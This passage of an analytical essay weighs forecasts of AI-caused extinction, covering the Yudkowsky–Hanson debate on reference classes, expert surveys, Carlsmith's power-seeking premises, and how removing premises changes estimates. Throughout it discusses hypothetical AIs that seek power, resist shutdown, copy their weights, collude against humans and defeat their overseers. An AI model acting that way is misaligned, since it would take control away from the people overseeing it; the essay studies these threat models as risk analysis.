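The same essay limits the method to work "broadly similar to a reference class of previous projects". *The Weak Inside View* (Yudkowsky, 2008) expands on this limit. Engineers can plot a moon rocket's path before anybody has launched one, because they can predict each part precisely. With homework or textbooks, the same kinds of trouble keep causing delays, so past results predict better than a detailed story does. But when something new changes the causes, Yudkowsky thought the outside view fails too, and people who try it end up arguing about which past cases count. He thought the best they can do then is picture the causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence is heavily one-sided, which he called the weak inside view.

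His example was Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips. In 2008 he wouldn't have bet against someone who extended the graph to 2015, but he objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligence, because human thought helps produce the trend. If minds running a million times faster replaced the engineers, progress should speed up, and he said he would be "downright indignant" if it slowed down. He declined to say how large the speedup would be.

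The two essays are consistent, since both treat past results as a good guide when the same causes are still at work. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an email to Hanson and others, had already claimed that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive, because the method needs cases that are almost like repeated draws from one source. He therefore didn't invent the limit in 2008 to exempt AI from his own advice. However, he was already arguing about AI in 2005, so he may have been readier to accept a limit that excluded it. This is a reason to check the limit carefully, though it doesn't make the limit wrong.

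Hanson had suggested collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how many came true and how soon. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had chosen this class with a result in mind, and asked why he didn't use predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson (2005) replied that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it. He quoted the psychology paper they were discussing, which warns that people normally treat important decisions as unique even when they have useful information about past cases. A forecaster therefore can't rely on the feeling that this case is different, because the textbook team presumably felt that too.

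The weak inside view also needs a track record. Yudkowsky said it would be interesting to know how often it had beaten simple extrapolation when the two disagreed, but he found it hard to think of a historical case. In 2010 a reader asked for evidence that it does better than chance. Hanson was sceptical too, and wanted a list of topics and dates showing what each method had predicted and which was right, which he noted would be an outside view of the weak inside view.

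### New ideas about distant things

On 3 December 2008, Hanson set out his own rule in *Test Near, Apply Far*, which was to test new concepts on nearby subjects, where we know a lot, before trusting them on distant ones. If somebody proposed a new kind of matter to explain the vast empty regions of the distant universe, Hanson would want them to look for it nearby first. He thought it "way too easy" to invent new concepts, and far-off subjects are the worst place to try them out because so little evidence can expose a bad one.

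Yudkowsky's ideas about minds that improve themselves were new. Hanson preferred ideas from the economics of growth, which hundreds of researchers had spent decades testing against data and against one another. Using these, he estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

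Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only ideas they could have tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. This matters because his rule would then have failed in a case that resembles the one in dispute. But observers who invented a new theory might have done no better. Yudkowsky admitted he might have failed in a similar case, wondering whether he would have looked at the first molecule that copied itself and foreseen birds and people, or just expected it to reach the edge of its tidal pool and stop.

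He also argued that a tested idea can still be ambiguous about the future. Suppose computers double in speed every eighteen months. The rule might concern eighteen months on the calendar or eighteen months of researchers' thinking time. All the data fit both versions, because researchers' brains have always run at the same speed. Now suppose the researchers are themselves programs running on the newest chips. On the first version nothing changes. On the second, the doublings take

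18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + …

months, which adds up to only 36 months for as many doublings as physics allows. No amount of past data on chips can show which version is right.

Hanson replied that he had already modelled machine workers using a standard growth theory. Yudkowsky found that the model in Hanson's paper made labour cheaper but left out what he cared about, which was minds that think faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions a model could contain before Hanson stopped calling it tested. Hanson said there was no sharp line and that people should be less confident the further they go from tested ideas.

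One reader asked why anyone had to choose a single model. If someone gives 30% weight to a new theory on which an event is 90% likely, and 70% to a standard one on which it is 1% likely, the overall chance is about 28%. Yudkowsky's argument about Moore's Law is a good reason to give his theory some weight. But being nearly certain of its conclusion requires giving it almost all the weight, and Hanson's rule is a good reason not to. Hanson later repeated in *Vet Abstractions* that his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is their reliance on untested concepts.

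### Four places to start

Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, complained about what he called "reference class tennis". One LessWrong user had dismissed an intelligence explosion by grouping it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly come true 0% of the time. Hanson compared it to earlier jumps in economic growth, such as those brought by farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human designers. He objected that whatever happened, somebody could say afterwards that it had resembled their class all along. Hanson replied that he had never tried to stop anyone from arguing, and that inside and outside views differ in degree.

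The same problem affects estimates of extinction. The rule used earlier for balls in a barrel adds one to the number of disasters and two to the number of cases. With made-up but not absurd counts, it gives very different answers:

- If 100 major new technologies have killed everyone zero times, the estimate is 1/102, or about 1%.
- If 200 past forecasts of doom have all failed, it is 1/202, or about 0.5%. But nobody would be here to count a forecast that had come true.
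- If five other human species died out after ours appeared, and we treat AI as a more capable new species, it is 6/7, or about 86%. Scientists still argue about how far our ancestors were to blame.
- If 10 out of 20 new rockets failed on their first launch, it is 11/22, or 50%. This is an estimate of failing at a hard task, so it applies to extinction only if failure is fatal.

Suppose four people start from these figures and all accept a causal argument that is 20 times as likely to look convincing in a doomed world as in a safe one. The person who started from the figure for technologies ends at about 17%, and the one who started from the figure for failed prophecies ends at 9%. The other two end at 99% and 95%. All four agree on the strength of the argument, and most of their disagreement comes from their starting figures.

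In 2021 Yudkowsky argued that comparing a new case to a class of past cases is only an analogy, not an outside view, if the new case differs from the past ones more than they differ from one another. Superhuman AI probably differs that much from the cases in all four classes. That is a good reason not to treat either 1% or 86% as a measured frequency, but a forecaster still needs a starting estimate.

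### The trick that never works

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when companies could afford to train an AI that would transform the world. She based the computation required on biological quantities, such as how much a brain performs while a child grows up or how much evolution needed to produce us. Her median date was around 2050. Yudkowsky attacked the method in December 2021 in "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He repeated his old objection about changing causes, arguing that brains and computers use computation so differently that a figure for one is almost no guide to the other. He declined to give his own distribution of dates, though he admitted that his behaviour suggested a median well before 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040.

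The subtitle, however, appeals to the record of past forecasts. Yudkowsky described earlier forecasts that had used the same trick, and cited a joke known as Platt's law, that people always predict strong AI is thirty years away. This is an outside view of AI forecasts, though in 2005 he had said there could be no outside view of AI's arrival. He can reply that he used the record only to support a causal argument. Even so, he grouped a new forecast with old ones when he thought the same mistake made them fail.

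The record may also be better than he suggested. In 2008 he said that Hans Moravec, one of the forecasters he criticised, thought AI should have arrived by then. But Moravec's 1988 book, as a reader pointed out, predicted machines as intelligent as people in about forty years, or around 2028, which no longer looks foolish.

Item 15 of the 2022 list applies the same method to alignment, with human evolution as the only case. Yudkowsky predicts that readers who prefer other evidence will be using an inside view and calling it an outside view. He is right that choosing a reference class requires a theory about which similarities matter, but his own choice requires one too, and Pope disputed that theory. Yudkowsky's own test can't be applied here, because a class with one member has no differences between members to compare with. After one failure in one case, the rule for balls gives (1 + 1)/(1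 + 2), or about 67%, so any higher probability has to come from the causal argument.

This premise counts as kept, since Yudkowsky still uses it for the same purpose. But in 2008 the weak inside view supported only loose, qualitative conclusions, and he now uses it to support a much stronger one, near-certain extinction. His best defence is the idea of an "antiprediction", from the December 2008 post *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. An antiprediction sounds startling but is only the weak claim that events won't hit a narrow target. If good outcomes are a tiny part of what could happen, "everyone dies" might be an antiprediction. But that holds only if nothing steers events towards good outcomes, and developers are trying to do so, however badly.

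Without the premise, the estimate drops a good deal. Suppose someone finds the causal case convincing enough to support a 97% risk, but allows a 20% chance that arguments of this kind are unreliable, and would put the risk at 5% if so. Their overall estimate is about 79%. Near-certainty therefore depends on the premise, though someone who put the risk at 79% would still be extremely worried.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

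Surveys show how unusual Yudkowsky's estimate is, though they can't settle a question like this. The largest survey of AI researchers is "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" by Katja Grace and colleagues, who got answers from 2,778 people with recent papers in leading conferences and journals. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants exchanged arguments for months and could revise their answers.

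| Who answered | When | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Late 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers | Late 2023 | The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 10% |
| Tournament's AI experts | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament's superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

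The second row describes a narrower event than the first and should not have a higher probability. Grace's team put the questions to different random groups of researchers, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the wording evidently affects the answers about as much as anything the researchers know. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more or less likely to reply. The answers are also old for this field, and the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out.

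None of these questions was conditional on somebody building superhuman AI by present methods, as the doom case is. If a superforecaster thought there was a 25% chance of that by 2100, an overall risk of 0.38% would imply a risk of about 1.5% if it happened, which is four times as high but still far below 95%.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can change without a change in estimates of the risk it poses. In the 2022 survey, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047, but the median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was 5% in both.

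The institute then tried to find out why informed people disagree so much. In "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks reading and arguing. The causal arguments hardly narrowed their disagreement. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The sceptics saw catastrophe as an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence, while the worried group thought trouble was the natural result of building something cleverer than people, which is close to a disagreement about reference classes.

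### How good have the forecasters been?

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, published two weeks after the 2022 list, Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, asked how much weight Yudkowsky's estimates deserve. His reasons for giving them a lot of weight were that Yudkowsky has probably thought about the subject more than anyone else and that he developed many of the original arguments. As reasons for giving them less, Garfinkel listed dramatic predictions from each stage of Yudkowsky's career. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he thought his own small group's AI would probably surpass people around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel's list also included Yudkowsky's confidence in a sudden, local takeoff and in the early arguments for AI risk.

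Readers objected that Garfinkel had selected Yudkowsky's failures, that some dated from when Yudkowsky was barely an adult, and that Yudkowsky deserved more credit for taking the danger of AI seriously decades before most experts. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

Yudkowsky's oldest predictions are weak evidence about his judgment in his forties, and he seems to have learned something from them. In 2008 he wrote that he had once forecast AI's arrival from Moore's Law, had felt "betrayed" when he saw the flaws in this, and had made only qualitative predictions from then on. This partly answers Garfinkel's complaint that he hadn't obviously learned the lesson. But he could stop predicting dates and still be too confident about everything else, and the later examples, such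 as his doubts about neural networks, are harder to excuse.

The more a reader relies on Yudkowsky's judgement, the more his record matters. Suppose he puts the chance of AI doom at 95%, other informed people put it at 5%, and the reader can't evaluate the arguments. Averaging the log odds with equal weight on each side gives 50%. If Yudkowsky gets only a quarter of the weight, the result is about 19%.

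Yudkowsky has also had successes. In late 2021 he and Paul Christiano estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, by 2025. Both thought it unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance and Christiano about 8%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score.

The superforecasters did much worse on the same question. In the 2022 tournament they put the chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 at 2.3%, while the experts put it at 8.6%. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked this forecast and three others, on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of about 10%, and experts about 25%. Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more, despite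 having the best general forecasting records.

The superforecasters expected slower AI progress than occurred, which weakens the case for relying on their 0.38%, since slower progress makes extinction by 2100 less likely. But the institute found that people who had been more accurate on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest. Even a superforecaster who multiplied the odds of extinction by ten to correct for the mistake would reach only about 4%. Most of the gap between 4% and 95% comes from disagreement about what a superhuman AI would do, and no forecaster has a track record on that question.

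## How near-certainty is calculated, and what removing a premise does to it

Someone can find every part of the doom case convincing and still not be nearly certain of doom, because probabilities shrink when they are multiplied. Suppose everyone dies only if six things all happen, and each has a 95% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance of all six is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74,

which leaves humanity about one chance in four of surviving. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, a person would have to be about 99.1% sure of each step.

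Now suppose instead that people survive only if five things all go right, and each has a 50% chance. Then the chance of survival is

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03,

so doom is about 97% likely, although nobody had to be more than 50% sure of anything.

These figures are only illustrations, and independence is doubtful in both. If the six steps towards doom always happened together or not at all, their combined probability would be 95%, not 74%. That is the maximum, because all six can't happen more often than the least likely one does.

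An estimate is conjunctive when several things must all happen for the result to occur, and disjunctive when any one of several would be enough. Real arguments mix the two. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), for example, argues disjunctively that AI would soon outperform human scientists, because speed, mathematical ability or some other advantage could be enough. If three such advantages each had an independent 70% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one was would be about 97%. One step in a conjunctive argument can therefore be very probable even if nobody knows exactly how it will happen.

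### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known conjunctive estimate comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, who was then at Open Philanthropy. It gives a probability for each of six claims about the years up to 2070, assuming in each case that the earlier claims are true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AIs that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
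| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%, and Carlsmith was inclined to add a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that don't require every claim to be true. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He warned that his original estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. When he entered low and high values for every claim, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

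The 5% isn't directly comparable to Yudkowsky's estimate, which assumes that somebody builds the AI. Without Carlsmith's first two claims, the remaining four give about 10%. Anyone redoing the estimate in 2026 would presumably raise the probabilities of the first two, since companies already sell agents that make and carry out plans, but that wouldn't change the 10%. To reach 95%, the probabilities of the last four claims would need to average almost 99%.

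Carlsmith was most doubtful about alignment and about whether the damage would grow into a loss of control. He thought developers might remove a lot of power-seeking by training against the examples they could see, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems. A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of losing control of the world. He expected failures on that scale to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, much as accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power. But he thought these responses could fail, especially if AI improved very quickly or if misaligned systems behaved well until people could no longer stop them.

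### Whether multiplying understates the risk

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called the report clear and well reasoned, but thought its 5% estimate was "much too low". Yudkowsky had already given a general reason to distrust estimates of this kind, under the name "multiple-stage fallacy". One of his examples was Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which is roughly what you get from even odds at each of six hurdles. But anyone who had seen Trump clear the first five would have learned that he was stronger than he looked, and should have given him better than even odds at the sixth.

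People find it hard to imagine in advance what they would have learned by each stage. They also hesitate to give any stage a probability as high as 98%, so each extra stage lowers the final probability, and they overlook ways of reaching the result that skip a stage. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter whose estimate was higher than the report's guessed that this fallacy explained much of the difference.

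Carlsmith listed all three problems himself. He also reformulated the argument with three premises and again got about 5%. This isn't an independent check, because he had tried to make the versions agree. Dung's paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* uses four premises to argue for a similar conclusion by 2100. The number of premises is partly a matter of presentation and shouldn't affect the answer, but Carlsmith pointed out that forecasting the conclusion directly can hide how many things have to happen.

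Jeff Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended multiplying the probabilities of stages after Yudkowsky criticised his estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman had wanted it to work, and before building his model he had decided what probability would make him sign up. He thinks going through the stages makes people less likely to fall for the planning fallacy. He is right that the method is sound, because multiplying probabilities that are correctly conditioned on one another always gives the right answer, and Yudkowsky's criticism is about the figures people choose.

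Carlsmith's figures may well be too low, for the reason Yudkowsky gave. If Carlsmith's first four claims have come true, AIs have done a trillion dollars of damage, probably after warnings that nobody acted on properly, and people in that world are likely to be bad at correcting such failures. If we therefore raise the fourth claim to 90% and the fifth to 80%, the combined probability of the last four claims goes from 10% to about 27%. If we also accept Yudkowsky's view of alignment and raise the third claim from 40% to 99%, it reaches about 68%. That is alarming, but even generous corrections don't produce near-certainty unless they remove almost all the doubt from every claim.

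Eli Lifland made a different complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought Carlsmith's report should have asked how people would reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, not just how they would avoid one. People who survive one AI's failed takeover may face another company's AI a year later. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at 10% a year, people would have about a 4% chance of surviving thirty years. If it started at 10% and halved every year as they learned, they would have about an 81% chance of surviving indefinitely. Lifland's complaint therefore strengthens the case for doom only if people learn slowly or never find a way to end the danger.

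### What has to go right

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at more than 90%. He argued that disaster was the normal result and that survival would require an unlikely series of events. He was answering readers who thought his scenarios for disaster required one.

He lists three main things that must go right. A leading organisation needs a workable plan for using AI to protect the world, and enough time to carry it out. Researchers need to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation also has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, without leaking the technology to less careful people.

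Soares accepted that these successes are correlated, so multiplying separate probabilities would make survival look too unlikely. People competent enough to solve one problem are more likely to solve the others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity is very competent about AI, in which case each of five necessary successes has a 90% chance. Otherwise each has a 40% chance. Each success then has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is about 13%, compared with about 3% if they were independent.

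Soares's estimate therefore depends mainly on whether people will quickly become much more competent at handling AI than they seem to be at everything else. He doubted they would, citing the American government's response to COVID, which included banning private tests. A critic could cite the vaccines that companies developed within a year of the outbreak. Neither example shows how competently people will handle AI, so a figure above 90% depends on a judgement that readers can reasonably dispute.

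The estimate also assumes everything on the list is necessary. Soares said some items could make up for others, since a very good technical solution might reduce the need for a well-run organisation. If five items each have a 50% chance, the chance of survival is 3% when all five are necessary, but 28% when two pairs are substitutes and only one success from each pair is needed. Bensinger has conceded that having many requirements isn't decisive in itself, because rocket launches also have many requirements and NASA's usually succeed.

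A commenter under the post complained that Soares had left out the step in which a misaligned AI defeats humanity. Bensinger replied that human intelligence is poor compared with what is possible. He noted that only about a year passed between an AI first beating a professional at Go and a professional last beating the best AI. His reply is a reason to give that step a high probability, but people fighting an AI for survival wouldn't be limited to a board and fixed rules.

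### Two maps of the argument

David Chalmers once asked for a standard version of the case for doom, with premises and a conclusion. Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, supplied one, but warned that people actually reach the conclusion from many pieces of evidence. He was writing about AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as a person can. His five premises are roughly these:

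1. As a strong default, such an AI will want to kill everyone if it can, provided it understands its situation and doesn't value human survival for its own sake.
2. As a strong default, it won't value human survival.
3. As a strong default, early developers will make it capable of killing everyone.
4. If a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination is very unlikely to come first, these defaults make it very likely that early AI will kill everyone.
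5. Such a breakthrough is very unlikely to come first.

Most of the arithmetic is implicit in the fourth premise. Bensinger saw that someone could accept three strong defaults and still deny that together they make doom very likely. He said he could answer by giving probabilities, or by defining "strong default" as strong enough to make the fourth premise true. That definition guarantees the fourth premise but makes the others harder to accept. If each default is only 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all three hold is about 73%.

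The fifth premise is stronger than the argument needs, because a breakthrough might come and still not be enough. Bensinger only weakly predicted that no breakthrough would come. He was more confident that people wouldn't do enough, partly because he thought humanity was very likely to destroy itself within five years of knowing how to build such an AI. He wrote that decades would give people far more chance to try things and fail.

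Kraus divides the argument more simply, asking whether alignment is hard enough that the AI will be misaligned, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds it. To a first approximation, we multiply the probabilities from the first two questions, and the answer to the third changes both. Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. Even if someone were certain to build such an AI, both probabilities would have to be about 99.75% to justify that figure.

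Kraus thinks each is open to doubt. Engineers can interrupt training and run tests, which natural selection couldn't do. Better security might stop an AI from copying its own weights, and cheap models could read everything it writes. Lost jobs or scams might alarm voters long before superintelligence arrives. In their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity responds badly to shocks and that other AIs might collude against us. Like the argument from COVID, these are claims about how people and AIs will behave that orthogonality and instrumental convergence can't settle.

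### Removing one premise at a time

To test the early premises, suppose that somebody builds superhuman AI by present methods, and write

P(D | B) = a · b · c,

where a is the chance that training gives the AI goals people couldn't survive, b is the chance that developers then fail to correct it in time, and c is the chance that it then kills everyone. A defender might enter 99%, 98% and 98%, which gives about 95%. A critic who entered 60%, 50% and 50% would get 15%. These figures are invented, but they show which part of the argument each premise affects.

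| Premise removed | Effect on a defender's conclusion | Substitute | Where critics enter a different number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks will fail | It stands | None needed | Nowhere in the sum |
| Friendliness must be proved | It needs a substitute | Safe training may not carry over to dangerous conditions | b |
| Advanced AI maximises expected utility | It stands, slightly weaker | Hard tasks train AIs to steer towards outcomes | a, and b if shutdown works |
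| Takeoff is sudden | It weakens to likely without a substitute | The first critical try, if practice on weaker AIs isn't enough | b and c |
| No argument persuades every mind | It weakens by a few points | A clever AI has no reason to give up its goal | a |
| Human values are complex | It mostly stands | Many bad goals fit the same training data | a |
| Neural networks are opaque | It weakens from near-certain to likely | None as strong | b |
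| A causal model outranks reference classes | It weakens from near-certain to likely | None | All three |

The forecast about neural networks is the easiest premise to remove. Removing it changes none of the three probabilities, because the doom case already assumes that somebody builds superhuman AI with neural networks.

If survival required a proof, b would be nearly 100%. Without that requirement, b depends on how likely other methods are to work. If there were ten, each with an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that all ten fail would be about 60%, and the defender's 95% would fall to 58%.

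Yudkowsky's substitute, in items 10 to 14 of the list in MIRI's edition, is that training done in safe conditions may not carry over to dangerous ones. If it doesn't, all ten methods may fail for the same reason, so having ten may be hardly better than having one. With b at 95%, the total is about 92%. The substitute can therefore support a very high estimate, but only for someone who agrees that the methods share a fatal weakness.

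Removing strict expected utility maximisation weakens the case less, since there are other reasons to expect AIs with goals. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists three reasons before looking for gaps in the case: goal-directed systems are useful, training may produce them unintentionally, and they may become more goal-directed over time, as coherence arguments suggest. Only the last depends on the theorems. Bensinger says an AI that steers towards outcomes can be dangerous even if it lacks a unified goal, a stable goal or a consistent view of itself. Carlsmith avoided relying on the idea of utility maximisation and still found a serious risk.

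Critics can still lower a. Carlsmith allowed a 20% chance that people wouldn't have strong incentives to build planning systems, partly because collections of specialised programs might do most tasks. If doubts like this reduce a from 99% to 80%, the defender's total falls to about 77%. Thornley's idea for an AI that doesn't resist shutdown would instead lower b, if somebody made it work in time.

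Hard takeoff is more difficult to remove without replacing it, because a defender who gives it up has to claim that practice on weaker systems won't be enough. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms finds it hard to say whether the first dangerous AI will be very similar to present models. Kraus suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares still assume a sharp threshold when they dismiss such practice as insufficient.

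Bensinger's post supports the political part of that suspicion. He wrote that rapid gains in ability are possibly the main reason he and his colleagues are more pessimistic than others about governments. If ability grew more slowly, governments would have more time to act, so b and c should both fall unless the defender has another reason to expect them to fail.

### Removing two premises together

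Sudden takeoff and opacity both help justify a high value for b, so we also need to remove them together. Suppose developers can correct a bad AI only if they have enough time and can learn what they need from the AIs they already have. If the defender gives these two conditions chances of 20% and 10%, and they are independent, developers succeed 2% of the time, which might be where the 98% for b comes from.

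Suppose the chance of having enough time is 70% without a sudden takeoff, and the chance of learning enough would also be 70% if networks weren't opaque.

| Premise removed | Developers correct the AI | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 95% |
| Sudden takeoff | 7% | 90% |
| Opacity | 14% | 83% |
| Both | 49% | 49% |

Removing the premise of sudden takeoff lowers the defender's estimate by only 5 points, because extra time does little to help developers who can't learn what is wrong. Removing opacity as well lowers it by another 41 points.

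This helps explain why Harms, who doubts that practice on weaker systems will be enough, can drop the premise of a sudden takeoff without changing his estimate much. Collier expects more from such practice. If she kept the defender's other figures but gave developers a 60% chance of learning what they need, her estimate of doom would be about 85% with a sudden takeoff and about 56% without one.
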